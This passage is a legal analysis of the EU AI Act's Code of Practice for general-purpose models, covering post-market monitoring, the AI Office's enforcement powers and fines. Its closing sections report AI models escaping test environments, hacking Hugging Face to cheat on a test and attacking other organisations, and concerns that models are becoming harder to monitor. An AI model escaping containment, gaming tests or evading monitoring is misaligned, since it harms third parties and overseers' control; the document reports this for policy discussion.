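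The third route is for providers who "do not adhere" to a code, which can include companies that have signed it. Suppose a Signatory refuses to let any outside evaluator use its model, contrary to Measure 3.5. It can no longer use the Code to show that it complies on that point, so it would have to show that it deals with the risk adequately in another way. If it can show this, it has probably not broken the law, though it has broken a promise. Otherwise it has failed to meet Article 55(1), just as it would have if it had never signed.

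The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its questions and answers on the Code. For the first year, it promised Signatories who were slow to implement the Code that it would not consider them to have broken their commitments, and also that it would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act". Making both promises suggests that the Commission sees breaking a commitment and violating the Act as different things.

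Article 89 gives some support to a stricter view. It allows the AI Office to monitor providers' compliance with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice", which could imply that adherence is part of compliance. However, Article 89 sets out what the AI Office may monitor and places no duty on providers. It also lets companies that build on a model complain about the model's provider. They must identify the provisions of the Act that they believe the provider infringed, so a complaint that cited only Measure 3.5 would be incomplete.

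According to the European Commission, a provider signs the Code by having a senior person with authority "to bind the provider" complete a form and send it to the AI Office. A Signatory can still withdraw at any time. If the AI Office revises the Code, it will invite Signatories to sign the new version, so a longer or stricter list of monitoring methods would not automatically apply to companies that had signed the 2025 text. It is less clear how long a company could keep relying on the old text after a revision.

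### Why the Code is weaker than a standard

The Code's objectives, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Adherence is still evidence, and probably good evidence, but the Commission can examine the facts and find that a provider who follows the Code has not complied with the Act.

A harmonised standard would put a provider in a stronger position because it gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission would have to assume that a provider following the standard complies with the duties the standard covers. It could still take action, but only after rebutting that presumption.

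Suppose a Signatory monitors its model as Measure 3.5 describes, but none of its monitoring methods reveal that fraudsters have been misusing the model for months. The Commission could treat the company's records as evidence in the company's favour and still conclude that the company had not properly assessed the risk. If the company had relied on a harmonised standard on monitoring instead, the Commission would have to show, for instance, that the company had not actually followed the standard or that the standard did not cover this duty.

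Even a presumption of conformity would be of limited use if the standard were as open as Measure 3.5, because a company would still have to show that its monitoring was "appropriate" before it could claim to have followed the text. Companies that want certainty about monitoring need more specific wording as well as stronger legal effect, but that wording would probably give them less choice of methods.

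No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, and there is little sign of one coming soon. In the months after the Code came out, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write one. The July 2026 amendments require the Commission to request new standards work "without undue delay", but only on the rules for high-risk AI systems.

If a standard arrives, the Code will lose its role. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) calls a code of practice "a temporary tool" for demonstrating compliance. Read literally, Article 55(2) would end every provider's right to rely on the Code on the day a standard appeared, even for duties the standard did not cover. A standard on testing and cybersecurity could then leave Signatories with no recognised text on monitoring. A court would probably avoid this result by applying the provision to each duty separately,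 but the Act does not address the problem.

### What counted as approval

Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code, and until July 2026 it was unclear what this meant. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces the original Article 56(6), which contained two procedures:

- The AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and published the result.
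- The Commission could "approve" a code by an implementing act (a binding measure that it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states) and "give it a general validity within the Union".

Only the first of these happened. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission published its opinion that the Code "adequately covers" both articles, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Board was to issue a separate assessment.

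The opinion concerns the text of the Code and does not establish that any company follows it, or that Article 55 requires everything in it. The Commission also accepted that the Code had no formal key performance indicators, and judged its reporting commitments adequate for the time being. Because the Commission knowingly approved a monitoring provision without measurable targets, it is harder for the AI Office to insist later that Signatories should have met such targets.

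If "approved" meant approved by implementing act, though, the Code never qualified, and companies that followed it fully would still have had to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, just like Meta. Article 56(6) gave this reading some support because it used "approve" only for the implementing act, and the Commission seemed to take the same view in an early FAQ.

The better reading was that the adequacy assessment was enough for providers to rely on the Code. The first sentence of Article 55(2) allows them to rely on codes without mentioning approval, and it would be strange for the text to require approval two sentences later. The lawmakers also seem to have borrowed from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, under which a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct and the Commission can then give it general validity. It makes sense for the lighter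 procedure to have the lighter effect, which here is only to help a company demonstrate compliance. The Commission adopted this reading in its guidelines, eight days after the Code came out.

#### What general validity would have added

The Act never explained what general validity would do. Most plausibly, the Code would have become the only set of rules by which any provider, signatory or not, could show compliance. That would have closed the third route. Meta would have had to give outside evaluators access to its most capable models and consider all eleven monitoring methods. It would not have had to use them all, because an implementing act approving the Code would also have approved its description of the methods as "examples".

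*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced Article 56(6), removing the power to approve a code by implementing act and the words "general validity". The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes its assessment.

In recital 41, the lawmakers explain that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so approval by implementing act is not strictly necessary. They add that providers should be able to rely on codes that have been "assessed as adequate". This all but settles what "approved" means. (The recital refers to Article 54(2), which is about companies' representatives in the EU. The lawmakers almost certainly meant Article 55(2).)

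Articles 55(2) and 89 still refer to "approved" codes, although Article 56 no longer contains a procedure called approval, and recital 117 of the original Act still describes the deleted power. A company could argue that no code can now be "approved". That argument would probably fail, because it would leave the word without meaning and contradict recital 41.

#### Is the Code part of EU law?

A bolder argument is that the adequacy assessment made the Code part of EU law. A voluntary text can have this status. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law, even though manufacturers were free not to follow it.

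If the same were true of the Code, the Court could rule authoritatively on what it means to "take into account the exemplary methods". But the methods would not become compulsory, because a text can be part of EU law and still offer a choice.

The 2026 amendments weaken this argument but don't rule it out, since the adequacy assessment has survived. The standard in *James Elliott Construction* gave manufacturers a presumption of conformity, whereas lawmakers have now written that codes give no such presumption. The summary in the European Commission's analysis of Commitment 8 gives the argument a little support by describing what the Code requires of "providers" without limiting this to Signatories, but loose wording in a summary is weak evidence of legal status.

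#### The remaining way to make rules compulsory

The Commission can still impose common rules under Article 56(9) if a code proves inadequate. According to its guidelines, these would apply to all providers. They could in principle include a compulsory list of monitoring methods, which neither the Code nor Article 55 contains.

The Commission would first have to find that the Code was no longer adequate. CADE notes that the 2025 opinion does not prevent a reassessment, and the AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years. The Commission might reconsider if Signatories failed to notice a series of serious incidents. Revising the Code would be much easier, though, and the Commission would probably try that first.

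### What the Commission promises and expects

In its guidelines and its questions and answers, the Commission treats providers that sign the Code differently from those that don't. The table combines these statements with the monitoring provisions of the Code and the Act.

| | Providers that follow the Code | Other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under Article 55(1) | The same | The same |
| What they show the Commission | That they follow the Code | What they do instead, and why it is adequate |
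| Focus of supervision | Adherence to the Code | Whether the other means satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and access to models | Possible | Possible, and perhaps more of them |
| The eleven monitoring methods | Must consider them | No duty to consider them, but the Commission suggests a comparison with the Code |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required, unless the model is exempt | Not specifically required |

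The European Commission offers Signatories "increased trust" because they will be open about how they comply. Their adherence may also count in their favour if the Commission sets a fine. Signatories can also use the Signatory Taskforce to hear how the AI Office thinks about monitoring before it publishes anything. This could matter quite a lot because the monitoring duty depends on what is "appropriate".

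The Commission also plans to take into account during enforcement that outside evaluation of models is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. Under Measure 3.5, a Signatory that could find only a few suitable evaluators can therefore expect some patience, but one that offered no access at all could not use the state of the field as an excuse.

Providers that have not signed the Code have more to explain than signatories do. They are to report their measures to the AI Office and show how these ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares their measures with the Code's. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists these reports among the documents that providers submit through its secure online platform.

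The Commission also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life. It explains that the AI Office will know less about what they are doing and will typically need more detail, including about changes to the model after release.

Article 55(2) requires these providers to demonstrate that their means of compliance are adequate, but it doesn't require a gap analysis. The Commission gives that as an example, so a company could submit a different kind of explanation and still comply.

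If a company carries out the gap analysis, it will have to address monitoring. It could explain, for example, that it has no bug bounty but that its own testers and outside researchers find the same kinds of flaw. It would then have considered at least one of the listed methods in writing without signing the Code. For the eleven listed methods, a thorough gap analysis may even involve more paperwork than the Code, which does not clearly require Signatories to record why they rejected each method.

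### How firmly the Commission is held to its guidance

The guidelines and the questions and answers are soft law, meaning official texts that guide behaviour but do not bind anyone as legislation does. The Court of Justice has dealt with such texts for decades, and two of its rulings are relevant here, though neither is about AI.

In *Grimaldi* (1989), the Court held that Commission recommendations do not create rights that people can enforce in court, but that national courts must take them into consideration, especially when they supplement binding EU rules. The guidelines on general-purpose models are not formally a recommendation, but a court would probably treat them similarly, consulting them when interpreting Article 55 while remaining free to disagree.

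*Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) concerned the Commission's guidelines on fines in competition cases. The Court held that an authority that publishes rules on how it will act limits its own discretion and can't depart from those rules in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment.

This second ruling mostly protects companies. Suppose the Commission accepted one Signatory's monitoring without a bug bounty, then penalised another with a similar model and similar monitoring for not offering a bug bounty. The second company would have a good argument that the Commission had treated it unequally and abandoned its promise to focus on adherence to the Code.

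It would be harder to argue that the Commission had promised to leave Signatories alone. A company that claims to have relied on an authority's assurances has to show that they were precise, unconditional and consistent. The Commission's assurances are fairly loose. It says it will "focus" on adherence, which doesn't exclude looking at other things, and it adds that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary". Its assurances are not entirely consistent either. On one page, it writes that it will not consider Signatories who are slow to implement the Code to have broken their commitments, but on another it writes only that it will "not necessarily" consider them to have broken them.

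Another difficulty for companies is that independent experts wrote the Code, so it is less clearly the Commission's own guidance than the fining guidelines were. A Signatory could answer that the Commission assessed the Code as adequate and announced that it would base its supervision on it. The Signatory could also fairly ask why the Commission was demanding a method that the Code gives only as an example.

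The Commission could reply that monitoring without a bug bounty was not appropriate for this model. It would still be applying the Code, so the dispute would be about the facts.

Because the Code is soft law, the Commission is also limited in what it can demand from companies that haven't signed it. It can't penalise such a provider merely for omitting a gap analysis, since no binding provision requires one. It would have to show that the provider had failed to demonstrate adequate means of compliance, or had breached another duty in the Act.

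### xAI, Meta and the list of Signatories

xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. The European Commission accepted this, and states that xAI must therefore show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. For monitoring, xAI is in the same position as OpenAI or Google, because it has committed to follow all of Measure 3.5, including the provisions on outside evaluators.

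The legal basis for a partial signature is slightly uncertain. Article 56(7) allows providers whose models carry no systemic risk to limit themselves to the obligations in Article 53, which is roughly the reverse of what xAI did. The Commission's guidelines go further and treat each chapter as optional, though a provider that opts out of one loses the Code's benefits "in that respect". A challenge seems unlikely, because the companies concerned benefit from the flexibility.

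The Commission discusses opting out of whole chapters, but not of individual measures. A company that objected to giving outsiders a version of its model with few safeguards presumably could not sign the Safety and Security Chapter but opt out of Measure 3.5. It would have to accept the Measure, not sign the chapter, or sign and then depart from the Measure. If it departed from the Measure, it would have to justify an alternative and would appear to have broken its commitment.

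The news site PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta had declined to sign the Code. Meta therefore does not have to consider the eleven methods, follow the Code's specific rules on access and retaliation, or use best efforts to gather information for forecasts of future risk. Its duties under Article 55 remain, so when it shows the Commission its alternative means of compliance for a model with systemic risk, it has to include some explanation of how it learns about new risks and serious incidents.

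The Commission could not reject that explanation just because it didn't include a bug bounty or free access for evaluators. Meta's means of compliance have to be adequate for meeting the Act, which mentions neither. But if Meta had no outside evaluation after release, the Commission could reasonably ask what other evidence Meta had that its safeguards still worked.

The European Commission's list of Signatories shrank from 28 companies and organisations, plus xAI, in April 2026 to 21, plus xAI, by September. Eight names had gone, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission does not explain the changes. Some of the eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed organisations that do not provide general-purpose models.

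None of the eight is known for developing leading models, so their departure probably makes no difference to post-market monitoring. All the large developers that had signed remain signatories. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are still not signatories.

Measure 3.5 also does not apply in practice to every Signatory on the list. A provider with no systemic-risk model may sign the Safety and Security Chapter voluntarily, and the Commission then expects it to specify which of its models the measures will cover. Many of the smaller Signatories probably have no model for which they need to consider a bug bounty.

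### Is the Code voluntary in name only?

Some lawyers doubt that companies have much choice about signing. In *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Irish law firm William Fry writes that the Code has turned from a voluntary framework into "something far closer to a baseline for proving compliance". It also warns of a two-tier system in which Signatories get a year's protection while they implement the Code and others face legal risk immediately.

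In the first year, the Commission could not yet fine any company, whether or not it had signed the Code, so the concern about that year was overstated. Signatories got a promise of goodwill and closer cooperation, which was useful but much less than immunity.

The point about a baseline is stronger, and recent practice supports it. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that the AI Office's first requests for information show that it expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is his description, not the AI Office's wording. If it is accurate, the AI Office is using the Code as a checklist for everyone. This differs slightly from the Act, which requires companies that have not signed to find another way to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the Code's chapters.

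That difference matters for Measure 3.5. If a company outside the Code has to comply with the Act by other means, it can leave out anything Article 55 does not require, such as free access for evaluators. If it has to match the chapter by other means, it needs a substitute for each part.

The Code is also the only text the Commission has assessed as adequate, and recital 117 calls codes of practice "a central tool" for compliance. Officials who have spent a year reading Safety and Security Frameworks will naturally compare an unfamiliar approach with them. A company that wants a quick, predictable answer has good reasons to sign.

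But lawmakers foresaw that some providers would decline to rely on the Code, and they allowed it. Recital 117 expressly covers providers who "choose not to rely on" a code or a standard. In July 2026 lawmakers also removed the only power that could plausibly have ended this option, which strongly suggests that they did not want the Code to bind everyone.

Signing has not spared companies from questions either. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that the Commission recently asked about safety incidents, are both Signatories. According to Uuk, the Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. So although the Code promises lighter supervision, a Signatory whose model causes trouble may well receive more requests than a non-signatory whose model doesn't.

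People who want strict enforcement sometimes blur the same distinction. Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and others call for both the Act and the Code to be "fully enforced". The Commission can legally enforce only the Act. Through the Code, it learns what a Signatory claims to be doing and has a standard of comparison, which may be enough to reveal a breach of Article 55.

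The objection is therefore mostly right about paperwork but wrong about legal duties. A company that stays outside the Code probably loses time and may face closer scrutiny. For monitoring, it mainly gains freedom from the rules on outside evaluators. It gains very little from avoiding the list of eleven methods, since a careful company would consider them anyway.

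## From a monitoring failure to a fine

The AI Office can ask a Signatory about its monitoring at any time, without first suspecting that the company has broken the law. But the Commission can fine the company only if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently infringed the AI Act or failed to cooperate in one of three specific ways.

### The AI Office's powers

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority worried about a model can ask the Commission to intervene. Articles 89 to 93, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, set out what the Office can do.

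Article 89 covers routine supervision, including checks on whether Signatories follow Measure 3.5. Under Article 90, the scientific panel (independent experts who advise the Office) can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk at EU level. The Office has also launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. The whistleblower tool may be more useful for detecting monitoring failures, since an employee is more likely than an outsider to know if nobody reads the reports submitted through a feedback form.

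Article 91 allows the Commission to request a provider's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power "the foundation of the enforcement architecture". A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can start with a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

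Providers must answer the Office's first requests, even though these are titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, which does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. The title could mislead a competition lawyer, because in EU competition law only a formal decision compels a reply. A company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer.

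If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even if it has no complaint about the provider. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

Evaluations are better at revealing a dangerous model than at revealing poor monitoring. Testers can establish that a jailbreak works, but they would need documents, logs or interviews with staff to find out whether the company had noticed it. Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to search a company's premises, so in a monitoring case the Office depends heavily on what the company hands over.

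Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The first item does not mention Article 55, so the Commission cannot use that item to request better monitoring from a company that monitors its model badly. It would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern. Even then, the company could object that monitoring is a way of assessing risk, not mitigating it, and the Code does place monitoring under risk analysis. Recital 114 weakens this objection because it gives post-market monitoring as an example of how to "assess and mitigate" risks.

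Oddly, the third and most drastic kind of measure does not depend on an evaluation. It only has to be "necessary and appropriate", but this would be very hard to show for a company whose one known fault was a thin monitoring programme. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters on 11 September that such measures were reserved for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

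Withdrawing a model may also achieve less than it seems to. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another. If anyone can download the model, existing copies will keep working after it is withdrawn.

A dispute can also end by agreement. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers mitigation measures during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. A company that offered to run a bug bounty would then be legally required to run one. This is probably the most direct way for one of the eleven methods to become an obligation, although it would bind only that company.

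### How the Commission has to proceed

The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They determine how the European Commission acts when it suspects a violation, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explained when the rules were still a draft. They add no new duties about how to run a model safely.

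They do make the power to evaluate models much more concrete. The Commission can request the model's weights (its parameters), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't study the tests and prepare for them.

Outside experts must be independent of the provider. To judge this, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management and staff, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing.

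A case that ends in a fine goes through these stages:

1. **Opening.** The Commission opens proceedings. It can use its powers to request information, evaluate the model and request measures before this point, so a company may face months of questions without being the subject of formal proceedings.
2. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission tells the provider what it believes the provider did wrong.
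3. **Access to the file.** The provider can ask to see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally see the rest of the file unredacted, and the Commission's internal documents stay closed to them.
4. **Reply.** The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can ask for more time.
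5. **Decision.** The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider breaks a binding commitment or the decision rested on misleading information.
6. **Review.** The provider can challenge the decision before the EU courts.

Under Article 101, the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so an appeal carries some risk. Article 94 also gives companies the rights they have under the EU's general market surveillance rules, such as the right to know the exact grounds for a measure and, normally, to comment before the authority takes it.

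The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, as a monitoring failure usually will be, the period starts only when the conduct ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A company therefore gains little by waiting for the period to run out.

The procedural rules give the Commission a surprisingly strong power to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The Act's articles on supervising and fining model providers do not mention interim measures. They only authorise the Commission to adopt detailed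 arrangements and procedural safeguards, so a company that lost access to the EU market in this way might well argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

### The four grounds for a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* contains a complete list of what a provider can be fined for. The examples in the table are invented.

| Ground | How it could arise from monitoring |
|---|---|
| (a) Infringing the relevant provisions of the Act | A provider has no way of noticing that criminals are using its model for cyber attacks, so its risk assessment is wrong |
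| (b) Not complying with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | A provider tells the AI Office that it runs a bug bounty, which it in fact closed months ago |
| (c) Not complying with a measure requested under Article 93 | After an evaluation, the Commission requests a specific safeguard and the provider does not introduce it |
| (d) Not giving the Commission access to a model for an evaluation | A provider refuses to let the Commission's experts test the version with the fewest safeguards |

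Departing from a Code Measure is not among the grounds for a fine listed in Article 101. A company could only be fined for it under ground (a), which covers breaches of the Act's provisions, and the Code is not one of those provisions. The wording of Article 101 supports this reading, because it mentions codes of practice only in a later sentence about the amount of the fine. If the lawmakers had wanted to penalise departures from a code, they would most likely have included them in the list.

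The best counterargument rests on Article 55(2) of the Act. If a Signatory departs from Measure 3.5 and cannot demonstrate an adequate alternative, it may have infringed Article 55(2) even before anyone proves that its risk assessment was poor. But the infringement would be the failure to demonstrate an alternative, which a company that never signed the Code could also commit.

### A Signatory with a poor answer

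Suppose a Signatory offers a chatbot to millions of people and monitors the model only by repeating its pre-release tests every three months, using none of the eleven methods. The AI Office learns of this from the Signatory's Model Report and asks why. The Signatory replies that its test results have not changed.

The reply is poor because it does not address how people use the model and suggests that nobody considered the listed methods. The company has almost certainly departed from Measure 3.5, and the records it has to keep under Measure 10.1 are unlikely to help it. The company can no longer rely on the Code to show that its monitoring is adequate.

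None of this is yet a ground for a fine. The reply is true, and if it fully answers what the Office asked, the company has complied with the request. Ground (b) covers false or incomplete answers, but not honest answers that reveal a weak safety programme.

The Office therefore has to connect the missing monitoring to one of the duties in Article 55. This is easiest if something has already gone wrong. For example, criminals might have used the model for months to write malicious software, and security researchers might have published samples, while the company's risk assessment still records no evidence of misuse. The Office could show that the assessment was out of date, that the evidence was public and that the company had no means of finding it, and its decision would not need to mention bug bounties. If the software had shut down a hospital, the company might also have breached its duty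 to keep track of serious incidents.

The Office's case is harder to make if there is no known harm, because repeated tests are arguably a way to assess risk continuously. The Office would probably have to identify a specific risk that the tests could not detect, such as an attack split into many harmless-looking requests. In competition cases, where the EU courts have most experience with fines of this kind, the Commission bears the burden of proof and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. A court would probably take the same approach here, although Article 55(2) at least requires the company to give its own explanation.

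The Commission also has to show intention or negligence. The Code matters here because a Signatory has undertaken to consider eleven ways of monitoring its model. It can hardly claim that it did not realise outsiders might report problems or logs might contain evidence of misuse. A Signatory that considered the methods and recorded sensible reasons for rejecting them has a much better defence, even if those reasons later turn out to be wrong.

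The case would probably end well before a fine. The company's cheapest option is to start analysing its logs as soon as the Office shows an interest. If the Office wants more certainty than a promise gives, it can ask the Commission to make that promise binding.

#### When the answer itself is the offence

The result is very different if the company gives a false answer. Suppose it says that it analyses its logs every week, when it disbanded the team responsible in the spring. The Commission can fine the company for that statement alone, without having to show that the model was dangerous, that the company missed anything or that Article 55 required it to analyse logs.

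Silence and omissions are risky for the same reason. If the Office asks for all internal reports on misuse and the company leaves out the worst one, the answer is incomplete. Lawyers can reply on a company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they supply. The Office probably cannot force a company to admit an infringement, because the Court of Justice has held in competition cases that the Commission can compel a company to hand over facts and documents, but not to make such an admission.

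It is less clear whether this ground covers information that the AI Office did not formally request. A Signatory sends its Model Report to the Office because of the Code, and the words "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" could be read to cover that report. The more natural reading ties these words to requests under Article 91, which the same sentence mentions just before them. The Office can avoid the problem by formally requesting the report.

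This may be one reason formal requests matter even when a company is cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A misleading answer to those requests would clearly be a ground for a fine.

A company with a monitoring problem is therefore usually safer being honest about it. If it admits that it has no bug bounty, the Office still has to do most of the work of building a case, which would be simpler if the company had invented one.

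### How large the fine could be

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For two invented companies, it works out as follows:

| | Smaller provider | Larger provider |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €200 million | €20 billion |
| 3% of turnover | €6 million | €600 million |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
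| **Maximum fine** | **€15 million** | **€600 million** |
| Maximum as a share of turnover | 7.5% | 3% |

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, and it weighs more heavily the smaller the company is. (The Act's reduced fines for small firms, which the next section covers, are in a different article.)

The maximum fine is the same for all four grounds, so a misleading answer about monitoring can in theory cost a company as much as the monitoring failure itself. This is unusually strict for the Act. Under Article 99, a company that misleads a national authority about an AI system faces a fine of at most 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

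Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers", whereas Article 99 refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law can cover a whole corporate group. If only the provider's own turnover counts, the maximum fine could be much lower for a provider with a much larger parent company. Article 101 also does not state whether a provider that both monitors badly and lies about it faces one maximum fine or two.

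These are maximum fines, and an actual fine could be far lower. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. A company that missed months of serious misuse should expect a larger fine than a company that set up an incident form late.

When setting the fine, the Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The Act does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. The Commission has indicated that adherence can count in a company's favour, which fits its promise of more trust for Signatories. It could also treat a broken commitment as a sign that the company knew what it should have been doing.

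That second point can be taken too far. If Signatories paid more than other companies for the same infringement, companies would have a reason not to sign, and the Code depends on their willingness to do so. A sensible compromise would be to reduce the fine only for commitments that the company kept. A Signatory that used none of the listed methods and had not considered them would then get little benefit from having signed, at least in a case about monitoring.

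### The first requests for information

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the first formal information requests followed on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation.

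Monitoring was one of the subjects from the start, and Soares lists it with protection against security threats and independent external testing. Constantin quotes a speech in Dublin on 14 October in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave a similar list that included "monitoring how models are used". Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

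The subjects of the requests closely match Measure 3.5, which covers both monitoring and access for outside evaluators. Because the requests went to providers in general and not only to Signatories, they also show that the Office regards monitoring as relevant to compliance with the Act. But the Office can ask about anything it needs to assess compliance, so a question about bug bounties would not mean that the Act requires them.

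### The Hugging Face incident

The most prominent case so far began before the Commission could impose fines. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing.

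Accounts differ on how the Commission found out about the incidents. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had privately informed the Commission before the incidents became public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*).

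The official was in a better position to know, but also had an interest in denying that the Commission had been taken by surprise. The two accounts may differ little, since OpenAI could have informed the Commission only shortly before publishing its post. On either account, the Commission learned of the incident from OpenAI.

That is a weakness, because companies do not always report incidents. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, in which its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was also reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

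#### Formal proceedings may be close

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests in October and November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced neither formal proceedings nor a fine.

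The expected cases mainly concern security and risk assessment during testing. Most of the eleven monitoring methods would have done little to prevent the incidents, since no user could have sent feedback about a model in an internal test. Monitoring comes up mainly in the additional questions from November, when the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the Commission opens proceedings and pursues that point, the result could be the first official view on hidden chains of thought.

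Unlike an ordinary monitoring case, these cases also raise the question of whether the Act covers the incidents. The lawyers in Constantin's article argue that it does not, because it exempts research and testing before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption may not cover everything that happened. It does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked real systems, though OpenAI had not intended that. One of the two models in the Hugging Face incident also seems to have been on the market already, since *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* describes only the other as unreleased. Post-market monitoring concerns models that people can already use, so a company accused of neglecting it could hardly rely on the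 exemption.

OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something that happened in July, because Article 101 did not apply until 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the underlying failure, such as an inadequate risk assessment, continued into August.

### Can the AI Office check what it is told?

According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, roughly one for each company that received a request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the whole Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two groups probably overlap. The Office can draw on outside experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation. Even so, it will struggle to examine every provider's monitoring in depth.

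Benifei told Soares that the Office has sufficient legal powers but needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise. Signatories of the open letter that Uuk describes similarly want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

Monitoring is especially hard to verify from outside. Anyone can see whether a company has a bug bounty page, but the Office would need to examine internal records to find out whether the company acts on the reports. The Office's small team will probably focus on companies whose models have visibly caused trouble, and on cases where a company's answers contradict what whistleblowers or victims report. A Signatory that uses none of the listed methods could go unnoticed for quite a while, but after an incident its monitoring would be one of the first things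 the Office asked about.

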